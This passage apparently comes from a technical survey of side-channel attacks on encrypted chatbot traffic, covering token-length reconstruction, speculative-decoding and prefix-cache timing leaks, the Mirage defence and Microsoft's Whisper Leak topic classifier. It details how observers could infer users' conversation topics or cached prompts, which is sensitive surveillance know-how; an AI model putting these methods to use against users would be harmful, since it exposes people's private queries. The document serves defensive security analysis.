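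Another test supports that suspicion. Weiss and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write new prompts on topics outside the UltraChat collection, and the success rate on first segments fell from 53% to 28%.

The figures so far come from token-length sequences with no tokens merged or missing. Weiss and colleagues then tested four services under the conditions they had found in captured traffic, where servers sometimes buffered tokens and sent them in groups. The table gives the share of first segments whose topic the researchers recovered.

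| Service | Without buffering | With buffering |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT marketplace | 53% | 50% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 41% | 30% |
| ChatGPT in a browser | 38% | 36% |
| OpenAI API | 18% | 18% |

OpenAI's buffering varied with the time of day and mostly affected the first two tokens of an answer. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained another version of their model on sequences with tokens merged at the rates they had observed over 24 hours. Copilot sent a preamble of variable length that hid the first two token lengths, so they trained a version without those lengths. The API always sent tokens in pairs.

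The attack on Copilot used a model trained only on GPT-4 answers. Copilot also ran on GPT-4, so the attack's success shows transfer between two services built on the same model. Weiss and colleagues take this success as evidence that the attack transfers between assistants, but it is weaker evidence for assistants with a different style.

### Limits of the attack

*What Was Your Prompt?* reconstructs the assistant's answers rather than the user's prompts. A prompt usually travels as one encrypted message, so the record lengths reveal its total size but nothing about its individual words. An attacker has to infer the question from the answer, which is often easy because assistants tend to restate the question before answering it, and even refusals usually mention what the user asked for.

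The attack also works best with one token per record. Pairing tokens, as OpenAI's API did, cut the success rate to about a third of what it was on complete sequences, even after retraining. Fixed pairs are still relatively easy to attack, because the attacker knows that every record holds two tokens. According to *NetEcho*, OpenAI has since moved to groups of varying size, which breaks the model trained on pairs. Grouped traffic is not necessarily safe, because other attacks use coarser information.

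The assistant's habitual phrasing helps the attack even more than token grouping does. When Weiss and colleagues trained their model on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's answers, it succeeded on only 5% of first segments, which suggests that most of the attack's success came from knowing how the assistant writes. The attack would probably have trouble with a private model trained to write in an unusual style, or with answers full of names and numbers. GPT-4, given the lengths and a description of the task, succeeded on only 0.07% of first segments, but it is long out of date, and a current model could do much better without special training.

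Finally, the attacker has no way to confirm a guess. Cloudflare raised this point after its engineers ran the researchers' code and reproduced the published examples, but found that accuracy varied widely with other prompts and models. A fluent reconstruction may be right or almost entirely wrong. The record lengths can expose some errors, since a guess with the wrong token lengths must be wrong somewhere, but they can't distinguish "liver function" from "sleep patterns", which have the same token lengths. A reconstruction would therefore be weak proof of what one person read on one occasion, though someone monitoring many users for a sensitive topic could tolerate many errors and follow up the likely matches by other means.

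Weiss and colleagues report that the vendors they contacted patched their systems within a month, except for Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic, which did not reply. Cloudflare, for example, added random padding. These patches covered the vendors' own services, so a company that runs an open model in its own confidential VM has to check for itself whether its server pads or groups the tokens it streams.

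## What the timing of streamed tokens reveals

Padding every record to the same size hides the token lengths, but an observer can still see when each record leaves the server. The total time for an answer of N tokens is the wait before the first token plus N − 1 inter-token times, the intervals between successive tokens. The initial wait and the inter-token times have different causes and reveal different information.

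### Where the delays come from

The wait before the first token mostly consists of queueing and prefill, when the model reads the prompt. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, approximate it as

wait ≈ a + b × L

where L is the number of tokens in the prompt, a covers fixed overheads such as scheduling, and b is the processing time per prompt token. An observer who knows a and b can work backwards to L. That tells the host little about the user's own text, because the host already sees the size of the encrypted prompt. It could tell the host more about text that never crosses the network, such as a hidden system prompt or documents that the guest adds to the question. A short question with a long wait on a quiet server suggests that the guest added a lot.

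Inter-token times reveal much less about content if the server uses no optimisations that shortcut the model's work. The model then makes one full pass for each token, which takes about as long for "the" as for "hepatitis". The pace depends on the model, the hardware, the load and, slightly, the length of the conversation so far. It differs enough between models that *LLMs Have Rhythm*, by Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, uses it to identify which model is answering. The number of tokens can also be revealing, and *Time Will Tell* (2024) points out that a provider cannot switch off this signal the way it can switch off an optimisation.

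Only some optimisations preserve this steady pace. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) surveys eleven optimisations. One of them, quantization, stores the model's numbers at lower precision and speeds up every token equally. Eight of the others do less work when the text is easy to predict, so the timing depends on the content.

OpenAI's models appear to have gone through this change in 2023 and 2024. Carlini and Nasr timed the first 100 tokens of answers to easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and to hard ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on both. The preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo that followed were about 10% faster on the easy requests than on the hard ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on the easy requests as on the hard ones.

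### How speculative decoding produces bursts

The best-known of these shortcuts is speculative decoding. It pairs the large model with a small, fast draft model and works in rounds:

1. The draft model writes the next few tokens, one at a time.
2. The large model checks all of them in a single pass. This takes far less time than generating them one by one, because the large model can score known tokens in parallel.
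3. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it disagrees with, and puts its own token in that place.
4. The next round starts from there.

Suppose the draft model proposes up to three tokens per round, each round takes 60 milliseconds, and the answer is again "I need more details about your rash."

| Round | Drafted | What the large model does | Tokens produced | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
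| 1 | I need some | Keeps "I need", changes "some" to "more" | 3 | 60 ms |
| 2 | information about your | Changes "information" to "details", drops the rest | 1 | 120 ms |
| 3 | about your skin | Keeps "about your", changes "skin" to "rash" | 3 | 180 ms |
| 4 | . (end of answer) | Keeps it | 1 | 240 ms |

If the server sends every token in its own record, the observer sees three records almost together, a pause, one record, a pause, three more records, a pause and a last one. If the server packs each round into one record as separate JSON events, in the format Cloudflare used, the bursts disappear from the timing, but the records are 97, 48, 102 and 41 bytes long. The pattern 3, 1, 3, 1 is visible either way. Padding each token to a fixed length would not remove it, since three padded tokens are still longer than one.

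The pattern depends on the text because the draft model predicts stock phrases and lists well but unusual wording badly. The pattern is also fairly repeatable. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) ran each of 50 medical questions twice and compared the sequences of token counts per round using cosine similarity. Two runs of the same question scored between 0.9 and 1, while runs of different questions scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

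### When timing counts as a leak

Cryptographers often define security by whether an attacker can tell two cases apart. Carlini and Nasr define a game of this kind for timing. It starts with a yes-or-no property of a conversation, such as whether it is about medical advice. The user flips a fair coin to decide whether to send a message that has the property or one that lacks it. The model streams back its answer, and perfect encryption hides every token. The attacker sees only the token times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ and must guess whether the message has the property. Timing leaks the property if the attacker can guess correctly with probability above ½.

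Researchers often rescale that probability into an advantage:

advantage = 2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1

A coin flip has an advantage of 0 and a perfect attack has 1. An attacker who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2.

Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) also define security through indistinguishability, and they apply it to packet sizes as well as times. Under such a definition, a streaming service is secure only if no attacker can do meaningfully better than chance at telling which of two conversations produced the traffic. A service fails this test even if the only requests an eavesdropper can tell apart are ones that no one would mind revealing. A proof of insecurity is therefore weak evidence of how much harm an attacker could do, and the experiments are more useful for judging that.

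### What observers have inferred from the bursts

Carlini and Nasr's simplest experiment used two such harmless requests, one for 50 random numbers and one for the first 50 numbers in order. They ran open models with five shortcuts behind an encrypted connection and recorded the gaps between packets. A simple statistical model, fitted to 100 queries made in advance, could tell the two requests apart almost every time. Counting is about the easiest text to predict and random numbers are among the hardest, so this test shows the leak at its strongest.

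In a more realistic test, simulated users asked for either medical advice or coding help over several rounds of conversation. After ten messages, the attack identified the correct topic in 89.5% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the shortcut. There were only two possible topics, and code differs from medical advice in far more ways than one illness differs from another.

The attack also worked on commercial services. For GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models tested, it distinguished the two number requests with 94.7% accuracy. This was possible because the two kinds of answer streamed at a similar pace for only roughly the first 50 tokens, after which the answers that counted in order switched to a pattern of a pause followed by two very fast tokens. On the ChatGPT website, a neural network that used packet sizes as well as times separated medical from programming questions with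 about 80% accuracy after one message. It also identified which of ten languages the user was writing in with about 50% accuracy.

The attack on Claude 3 Opus at first succeeded only 60% of the time, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. The gaps between packets then no longer matched the gaps between tokens. But each token came in its own JSON object of about 150 bytes, so Carlini and Nasr could count the tokens in a packet from its size. After correcting for the grouping, they told the two requests apart every time.

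In the commercial tests, the observer recorded traffic on the machine hosting the user's virtual machine, not the server's. The recordings therefore included internet delays that would be absent from recordings made on the server's host.

#### Sizes hold up better than times

Wei and colleagues argue that an eavesdropper should read the bursts from packet sizes. Their target was a chatbot answering 50 known medical questions, so a random guess would be right 2% of the time. The attacker recorded up to 30 answers to each question in advance and trained a classifier on the sequence of packet sizes. The table shows the best results for four kinds of speculative decoding. The temperature setting controls how much the model varies its wording.

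| Method | Where the guesses come from | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of earlier conversations | 100% | 99.6% | 40% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% | 20% |
| LADE | Word sequences seen earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% | 18.8% |
| EAGLE | The large model's internal features | 77.6% | 24% | – |

The last column is closest to real use, because users do not phrase their questions as an attacker did when training the classifier. Wei and colleagues also trained the classifier without the real questions, using questions about 50 common diseases that GPT-4o had chosen. The classifier then named a disease with symptoms similar to those of the right one in 23% to 36% of cases, compared with 6% for a random pick from the same list. These results would mislead an attacker about most individual patients, but they could still help someone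 sort through a large number of them.

The EAGLE test ran on vLLM, a widely used inference server, with the client more than 1,500 miles from the GPU. At the lowest temperature, the times between packets alone identified 14.4% of the questions, compared with 77.6% for packet sizes. When the team simulated a heavily loaded server, the share identified from timing fell to 6.4%.

The team reports exactly the same accuracy for sizes with and without load, which suggests that it assumed load has no effect. That assumption is reasonable when each packet holds a whole round. In this test, though, the team had modified vLLM to send each token separately, and the attack reconstructed rounds by grouping packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other. The size signal therefore also depended on timing, and a badly congested network might have disturbed it.

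The 14.4% is also a low estimate of what a host could achieve, because a host would record the packets before they had travelled 1,500 miles. A host could also combine packet sizes with times. Soleimani and colleagues used both to work out the size of each token and whether the server had produced it with a shortcut. From this they inferred private attributes in medical and financial applications with 71% to 92% accuracy on vLLM and 50% to 90% on ChatGPT.

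#### Attacks that need to send text

An attacker who can add words to the user's prompt can learn much more. Carlini and Nasr gave a model a secret number and appended a question about its first digit. They looked for wordings that the large model could answer reliably but the draft model couldn't. When the question was "When looking at that number, is X the initial digit?", the draft model always answered "no". If the true answer was also "no", the large model accepted the draft and could release the second token at once. If it was "yes", the large model rejected the draft and the second token had to wait for another round. The timing revealed the answer 97.2% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the plainest wording.

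In another version of the attack, the user's secret was one of 1,000 known questions, and the attacker had the model answer it repeatedly with different instructions attached, such as "speak like a pirate". With 100 instructions, the attacker could identify the question from the timing every time. Twenty were enough when Carlini and Nasr ignored network latency, as a host largely could.

The host of a confidential VM can't insert words into an encrypted prompt without a partner, such as a company whose application wraps each user's text in its own template before encrypting it.

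A customer with an ordinary account can copy out the contents of the store that REST uses to guess tokens. Runs of tokens that REST guesses correctly arrive in bursts, so each burst reveals a sequence in the store. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours from a store built on 120,000 conversations. If a confidential service filled such a store with its users' chats, the operator could sign up and read pieces of them.

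### Prefix caching

Prefix caching can shorten the wait before the first output token. The server keeps the attention cache from earlier prompts. When a new prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one, the server reuses that part of the cache and processes only the rest of the prompt. The cached results for a token depend on every token before it, so the match has to begin at the first token of the prompt.

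In measurements on production hardware, *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) found that a prompt whose first 2,119 tokens were cached from an earlier prompt took 22% as long as an uncached one. With 1,447 shared tokens, it took 37% as long. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou et al., 2026) found that the gap between cached and uncached prompts also grows with model size and shrinks on faster GPUs. The gap was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters.

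If the server shares its cache between users, anyone with an account can exploit the gap. For example, a hospital's assistant might build prompts that begin "Summarise the notes for patient", followed by a name. The attacker sends that opening with a candidate name and times the answer. A quick answer means that someone has recently asked about that patient, and the attacker can then keep the name and start guessing the next words. The attacker must know or guess everything before the secret, so servers that start every prompt with the same long preamble are the most exposed, while those that start each prompt with a user identifier are nearly immune.

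*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. Eight of them cached prompts, and seven of those shared the cache among all their users.

A host can use the cache in two ways. It can open an account and send guesses like any other user, with the advantage of timing the answers at the server. It can also watch other people's requests without sending any itself. If a large encrypted prompt gets an unusually quick first token, the server has probably found the start of the prompt in the cache, which suggests that the user is continuing an earlier conversation or has sent a document the server has already processed. This passive method is inferred from how caching works, and it would reveal that text was reused but not the text itself.

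### Hiding cache hits

One defence is to give each user a separate cache, but users then lose the benefit of shared openings. Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, keeps the shared cache and delays some answers.

A guessing attack has to try many different continuations of the same opening, so Mirage keeps a score for each user on each sensitive opening. The score rises by one with each new continuation and decays slowly. By default, the first continuation gets an answer at normal speed. A second one soon afterwards pushes the score over the limit, and Mirage begins to delay that user's answers for that opening. After two quick guesses, the score takes about 138 seconds to fall back below the limit if the user makes no further guesses.

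Mirage uses recent cache misses to continually re-estimate a and b in the formula for the wait. It adds a margin to cover about 97% of genuine misses and holds the first token until the resulting delay has passed. It shifts all the later tokens by the same amount, because holding back only the first would release the others in a burst and reveal the delay.

Yan and Zhang tested Mirage against three published attacks on three models. The table gives the success rates on the largest, DeepSeek-14B, with up to 10,000 guesses per secret.

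| Attack | What it recovers | No defence | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyBird | One token, out of 467 candidates | 92.4% | 0.2% |
| InputSnatch | A name and a medical condition | 59.4% | 0.4% |
| OptiLeak | One token, from the order in which answers return | 68.8% | 0.0% |

Separate caches were about as effective, but they raised the median wait on this model by 44% to 46% even for harmless requests, while Mirage raised it by no more than 1.5%. In a test on Llama-3-8B with 24 requests per second, Mirage sustained about 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches. Mirage mainly delays requests with openings that appear to be under attack, for which the wait on the same model rose from 150 to 418 milliseconds.

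Some leakage remains. A classifier trained to separate delayed cache hits from real misses scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Yan and Zhang treat that score as an accuracy, which gives an advantage of 2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06, and conclude that an attacker would need about 17 delayed guesses to gain one bit of information. Their stronger classifiers, which also used inter-token times, reached 0.63 on DeepSeek-14B. The same rough conversion gives an advantage of 0.26, or about four guesses per bit.

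Mirage was not designed with a hostile host in mind. Yan and Zhang assume that the hypervisor is secure and that the attacker is an ordinary customer who sees only the answers to his own requests. Two of their design choices look risky if the host is the attacker:

- Mirage delays the tokens at a gateway while the GPU carries on at full speed. If the gateway runs outside the guest, the host sees the tokens before the delay. If it runs inside, the network traffic is safe, but a host that managed to time the encrypted GPU transfers could still tell a hit from a miss.
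- Mirage keeps a separate score for each logged-in user and pools only anonymous traffic. An operator who registered several hundred accounts could apparently make several hundred guesses at full speed, about as many as EarlyBird needs to try every candidate.

Separate caches avoid both problems, because one user's request never speeds up another's. For a confidential service, that may be worth a longer wait.

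### How shared batches blur the signals

Most of these experiments ran on lightly loaded servers. On a busy server, each pass of the model takes as long as the whole batch requires, so one user's long prompt can delay the next token for everyone in the batch.

Pennas and colleagues measured how load affects the timing leak from prefix caching. As they sent more requests per second to a model with 13 billion parameters, the timing gap between cached and uncached prompts shrank until the two were hard to tell apart, because queueing took much longer than the computation that the cache saved. A high enough load practically eliminated the leak on all the models they tested. However, an attacker can wait until demand is low, and a host could reduce the load itself by holding back other users' packets.

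Batching does less to hide speculative decoding. Load lengthens the time between rounds but doesn't change how many drafted tokens the large model accepts, so an observer who can tell where each round ends can still see the pattern of 3, 1, 3, 1. The host may be better placed to find those boundaries than an eavesdropper who sees only one user's traffic. In a shared batch, every user whose answer is in progress normally receives at least one token per round, so records for different users should leave the guest at nearly the same moment. The host could use these shared departure times to identify the rounds, even irregular ones, and then count one user's tokens in each. This method is untested, and it would fail if a gateway merged the connections or if the guest collected tokens over several rounds before sending them.

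### Whether current systems still leak

Speculative decoding has become more common since these attacks appeared. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Google uses it in Search's AI Overviews and with its Gemma 4 models, and that vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM have it built in. A company that runs an open model in a confidential VM may well use one of those servers. The usual speed-up, which Wei and colleagues put at two to five times, gives it a strong incentive to turn the feature on.

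Multi-token prediction, which DeepSeek uses in production according to *NetEcho*, could leak information in a similar way. The model learns to predict several tokens ahead, and the server can use the extra predictions as a draft. The number of tokens per round still depends on how predictable the text is. If the model drafts only one extra token, each round produces one or two tokens, so the pattern would carry less information than the longer runs in Wei and colleagues' tests. *NetEcho* describes multi-token prediction only as a potential side channel and does not measure the leak.

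According to *NetEcho*, many APIs now send several tokens in each packet, which leaves an observer with fewer and coarser time gaps. Large groups make streaming less pleasant for users, which limits how many tokens providers can put in each packet. Grouping did not protect Claude 3, because each token kept its own JSON wrapper, but it would hide more on a server that joins the text of several rounds into a single event.

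The published accuracies for commercial services can also go out of date quickly. Carlini and Nasr trained their classifiers once and reused them for a month. The attack on Claude 3 worked as well at the end as at the start, the one on GPT-4 slowly got worse, and the one on GPT-3.5 fell to chance accuracy after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. An operator attacking a guest on its own machine could keep collecting new training examples, provided the service accepted its queries. Forough and colleagues report that no one has systematically studied the side channels of speculative decoding inside hardware-protected environments.

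## Recognising the topic of a conversation from sizes and times together

An observer doesn't need to reconstruct any text to tell whether a user is asking about a particular subject. A government looking for talk of a banned protest, or an employer looking for questions about unions, needs only a yes or no for each conversation. This takes far less information than recovering the wording of an answer, so traffic too coarse for reconstruction may still reveal the subject. For example, if a server sends tokens in groups, answers on one subject may produce groups of similar sizes in a similar order.

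According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), a paper on privacy attacks against AI agents, padding and token batching have made the token-length attack of Weiss and colleagues ineffective under current conditions. *NetEcho* reported recovering conversations despite such defences, but *SkillWatermark* states that it succeeded only in fields with a structured vocabulary, such as medicine and law.

The yes-or-no approach comes from website fingerprinting, an older line of research on identifying which page someone is visiting from their encrypted web traffic. The observer visits the pages of interest, records the traffic and trains a classifier on it. Carlini and Nasr had already separated medical from coding conversations by timing, and *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* later sorted prompts into six categories. In both studies, every conversation belonged to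 one of the listed topics. An observer of real traffic has a harder task because almost all conversations are about other topics.

### The Whisper Leak experiment

In *Whisper Leak*, published in November 2025, Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft tested this harder task on 28 models. Their target topic was the legality of money laundering, and they had a language model write 100 questions about it, such as "Are there any circumstances where money laundering is legal?" They sent each question 100 times to every model, for up to 10,000 target conversations per model. As background, they mixed in 11,716 questions on other subjects from a public Quora collection, sending each one once.

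When the same question is sent 100 times, the provider may cache it and answer faster. A classifier could then learn to spot cached answers and only appear to recognise the topic. To prevent this, McDonald and Bar Or inserted extra spaces at random places in every question, both target and background, so that no two queries were identical.

They recorded the traffic at the user's end of the connection, on the cloud machines that sent the questions. They extracted the sizes of the TLS records in each answer and the intervals between them. McDonald said in a podcast interview that collecting the data for one model took about a week on one virtual machine.

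They trained three kinds of classifier:

- **LightGBM** builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.
- **An LSTM** is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. This one read the records in both directions.
- **A BERT-based model** started as a small language model trained on ordinary text. McDonald and Bar Or sorted the sizes into 50 ranges and the times into another 50, gave each range its own new word, and trained the model to classify the resulting "sentences".

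McDonald and Bar Or trained three versions of each classifier, using only sizes, only times, or both. In each trial, they kept 20 of the 100 phrasings out of training and used them for testing. They ran five trials with different random splits and reported the median.

### How well the classifiers picked out the topic

Each classifier gives a conversation a score between 0 and 1, and the attacker flags conversations that score above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of conversations about the target topic that the attacker flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the target topic. A lower threshold raises recall but usually adds false alarms, which lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUPRC, which is 100% for a perfect classifier.

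A classifier that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of positives in the test data, according to *CoCoScore*, a paper on text mining. In the money-laundering test that share was probably about 46%, so a score of 75% is only about 29 points better than guessing.

The table gives results for some of the models. The middle three columns come from the LSTM, and "best" is the highest score from any classifier.

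| Model (and host, where two hosts served it) | Tokens per message | Sizes only | Times only | Both | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.0% | 63.5% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1 | 98.3% | 75.4% | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 1 | 81.3% | 81.8% | 88.5% | 93.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
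| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 76.3% | 82.4% | 83.1% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 78.3% | 81.6% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1 | 74.9% | 57.3% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% |

McDonald and Bar Or say 17 models scored above 98%, but their results show only 12, or 13 counting one at exactly 98.0%. Seventeen models scored above 97%. This small error doesn't change the overall finding that the attack worked very well on more than half of the models and noticeably less well on the rest.

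The LSTM recognised topics mainly from sizes. Averaged over all 28 models, it scored 89% with sizes alone, 71% with times alone and 90% with both. (The "average" row in the paper gives higher figures for sizes, but they are not the means of the columns.) On one Llama 3.1 model, adding times to sizes lowered its score from 97.8% to 76.3%.

Times helped most on some of the services where sizes were less revealing. For Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six tokens per message, the two signals together scored 11 points higher than either alone. For the Gemini models, times alone worked better than sizes alone. A host with cleaner timing might therefore gain most against servers that group their tokens, though nobody has measured this.

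Grouping alone did not reliably hide the topic. Qwen2.5 sent more than four tokens per message and was still almost perfectly recognisable, which surprised McDonald. The serving software seems to matter as much as the model. GPT-4.1 mini scored 98.0% on OpenAI's service and 89.7% on Microsoft's. Such gaps need some caution, because the same classifier scored 91.3% on the first collection from Microsoft's GPT-4o mini and 97.5% on a second, which was made for a test of padding and scored before any padding was added.

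Several of the most exposed models have open weights, including DeepSeek R1 at 99.4% and Llama 4 Maverick at 99.7%, so a company could run them in its own confidential VM. The traffic would then depend on the company's server settings. The published scores predate the fixes that OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft made between August and October 2025, so they apply to unprotected streaming, not to those companies' current services.

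#### Recognition before the answer ends

In a live demonstration, Bar Or ran a classifier on an answer as it arrived, and the score rose close to 1 while the model was still writing. This suggests that the classifiers' high scores don't come simply from learning how long answers about money laundering tend to be. He also tried questions about money and about laundry machines, which the classifier did not flag. These checks were informal, but a host that recognised a topic this early could cut the connection before the user had read the answer.

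Randomness in the model's wording made little difference either. McDonald and Bar Or varied GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1 and found no statistically significant change in the score. A higher temperature weakened most of Wei and colleagues' attacks, but those had to tell individual questions apart, whereas a topic classifier needs only the features that answers on the topic share.

### What 100% precision means when the topic is rare

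AUPRC depends on the mix of conversations in the test. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* gives an example in which the same classifier, catching half of the positives each time, has a precision of 75% on balanced data and 25% on data with many more negatives. McDonald and Bar Or tested on a roughly balanced mix, then projected their results onto traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about the target topic, because few chatbot users ask about money laundering.

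The projection needs two numbers from the test, the recall and the false-positive rate, which is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. For every target conversation, the attacker correctly flags a number equal to the recall, and wrongly flags 10,000 times the false-positive rate. So

precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false-positive rate)

Suppose a service handles 10 million unrelated conversations and 1,000 about money laundering. A classifier with 50% recall flags 500 of the 1,000. If it also flags one in every 2,343 unrelated conversations, it produces about 4,270 false alarms, and only 10.5% of the flagged conversations are about money laundering.

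In the projection, precision was 100% at recalls of 5% to 20% for 17 of the 28 models, and it stayed at 100% at 50% recall for eight of them. In its blog post, Microsoft described this as "no false alarms" and said that a government or internet provider could reliably identify users asking about a sensitive topic.

#### How many unrelated conversations were in the test

The strength of that claim depends on how many background questions the classifiers were tested on, which *Whisper Leak* does not state. Its description assigns all the background questions to training and validation, which would leave none for testing. McDonald and Bar Or presumably held out a fifth of them, as they did with the phrasings, which would be about 2,343 of the 11,716 questions.

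The published figures fit this guess well. With 2,343 test negatives, a single false positive gives a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall and 2.3% at 10% recall, and both values recur in the results. At 50% recall, three false positives give 3.8% and four give 2.8%, and both of these values also appear. Random guessing on 2,000 target conversations and 2,343 others would give an AUPRC of 46%, almost equal to the lowest score of any classifier. One recurring value, 1.1% at 5% recall, fits only if there were slightly fewer negatives, which is plausible because some providers' content filters rejected a few of the background questions.

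With a test of this size, the formula cannot give a precision between 10.5% and 100% at 50% recall, because a single false positive lowers the result from 100% to 10.5%. A result of 100% therefore means that the classifier flagged none of about 2,343 unrelated conversations.

#### How low the precision could be

The traffic test gave no false positives in 2,343 unrelated conversations, but its true false-positive rate could still be above zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains a standard rule from medicine for this situation. If none of the n patients in a trial has a side effect, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n. For the traffic test, that is 3/2,343, or about one false alarm in 781 unrelated conversations.

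| Recall | Published precision for the 17 models | With one false positive in 2,343 | At the 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 100% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 100% (eight models) | 10.5% | 3.8% |

Given this test, the true precision could therefore be anywhere from a few percent, or less, to nearly 100%. In Microsoft's scenario of one target conversation among 10,000 others, the attacker might flag no innocent users, or about 13.

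The five trials used different random splits, so together they covered more of the background questions than one trial did. But even if a classifier had been tested on all 11,716 without a false positive, the same rule would give a lower bound on precision of only 16% at 50% recall. To show a precision of at least 90%, an attacker would need to test about 540,000 unrelated conversations without a false positive. Choosing the best of several classifiers for each model, as McDonald and Bar Or did, also tends to inflate the result if the choice is based on the test scores.

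Website fingerprinting researchers have a convention for this problem. In *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, Wang (2018) uses the same formula, with an extra term for confusing one monitored page with another. When a test produces fewer than ten false positives, he reports only a lower bound on precision. In his example, two false positives among 50,000 unrelated pages give an estimated precision of 90%, but he would report it as "at least 70%". By that convention, the 100% figures would become the numbers in the last column of the table, or close to them.

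McDonald and Bar Or warn that the projection extrapolates from the test set to an extreme imbalance, that real traffic may differ, and that "conservative interpretation is warranted". Microsoft adds that the volume and diversity of the collected data limit the precision estimates. These warnings are fair but much less prominent than the 100% figure.

#### Less extreme ratios

The ratio of 10,000 unrelated conversations to each target conversation is an assumption, and the attack's precision is much higher at lower ratios. At 50% recall and the pessimistic false-positive rate of 3/2,343, precision is at least 28% with 1,000 unrelated conversations per target, 80% with 100, and 97% with 10.

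Those ratios may fit some confidential VMs better. A guest that serves a single hospital or law firm handles a narrower range of subjects than a public chatbot, so each one comes up more often. But its other conversations resemble the target topic more closely. A classifier that easily separates money laundering from Quora questions about plant cells might often mistake tax fraud for money laundering, which would raise the false-positive rate.

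### More data and repeated conversations

McDonald and Bar Or regard their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could do. Their best evidence is a larger collection from GPT-4o on Microsoft's service, with 121,111 conversations and 9.4 background questions for each target question. All three classifiers improved with more of this data, and the BERT-based one improved most. The collection would also have allowed a stricter test of false alarms than the main experiment did, but the published results from it include only AUPRC scores, not precision figures for rare topics.

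They also expect conversations with several messages to reveal more than the single questions they tested, and note that an attacker could wait for the same user to trigger several alarms. For illustration, suppose every user has two conversations, and one user in 10,001 asks about the target topic in both while the rest never do. The classifier detects 50% of target conversations and wrongly flags one in 2,343 of the others. If its errors are independent, flagging only users who trigger it twice raises precision from 10.5% to about 99%, but catches only a quarter of the targets.

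The errors would probably not be independent. An accountant who often asks about financial rules might repeatedly trigger false alarms, and the attacker would grow more confident each time. The method also requires linking conversations to one person, which a gateway or relay can prevent.

An attacker can choose which topic to look for after recording the traffic, since, as Bar Or noted, they could train the classifier later. A host that keeps its packet logs could do this when a new subject becomes sensitive, provided it can still query the same model in the same configuration. Bar Or added that an attacker might need a separate classifier for each model, because traffic differs so much between models.

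### One topic and an artificial background

Money laundering is the only topic in the experiment, and the 100 questions cover a narrow part of it. Many are variations on "Is money laundering illegal?", such as "Hey, is money laundering illegal?" and "Isn't money laundering illegal?", so a held-out phrasing often closely resembles one of the 80 used for training. Most of the questions also invite the same reply, which confirms that money laundering is a crime and then explains the law. The classifiers may have learned to recognise this reply rather than the subject as a whole. They might miss a user who pastes in a bank statement and asks whether the transfers look suspicious.

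The reverse error is also possible, since "Is insider trading a crime?" would probably produce an answer with a similar shape. The experiment did not include a set of such near misses. A fairer test would use many topics, with background questions chosen to resemble each one.

Real conversations also differ from a list of Quora questions. Users ask follow-up questions, share long documents and request code. Critics of website fingerprinting have long objected that artificial background traffic is similarly unlike real traffic. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) tested how much this matters in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*. They ran a relay in Tor, a network that hides which sites its users visit, and used real users' traffic as the background without trying to identify it. They generated the visits to monitored pages themselves.

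The best attack reached 95.6% precision and 92.2% recall with ten unrelated visits for each monitored one. On an older laboratory dataset with an artificial background, the same classifier had reached 95.1% precision and 94.0% recall. So a classifier that works in the laboratory can also work on real traffic. However, web pages differ from chatbot answers, and the task is far easier at a ratio of ten to one than at 10,000 to one.

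The same experiment shows that timing patterns learned in one location can fail in another. When Shadbeh and colleagues trained the classifiers on traffic from Australia and tested them on traffic from Canada, two recent ones that depend heavily on timing almost stopped working, with recalls of 3.1% and 0.4%. Training on both locations brought their recalls back above 95%. The classifier that used only the direction of each packet kept working throughout. A host would largely avoid this problem if it recorded its training examples on the machine it was watching and matched the server's load.

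## What request counts, lengths and bursts reveal

A server can hide individual tokens by sending its answer all at once or in a few large pieces. The host can then no longer measure each token's length or timing, but it still sees when each request arrives, how many bytes travel in each direction, how long the server takes and how often each client returns. These measurements reveal little about wording, but they can reveal the kind of task, the result of a classification or the model that is answering.

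### Upload size, answer length and pauses
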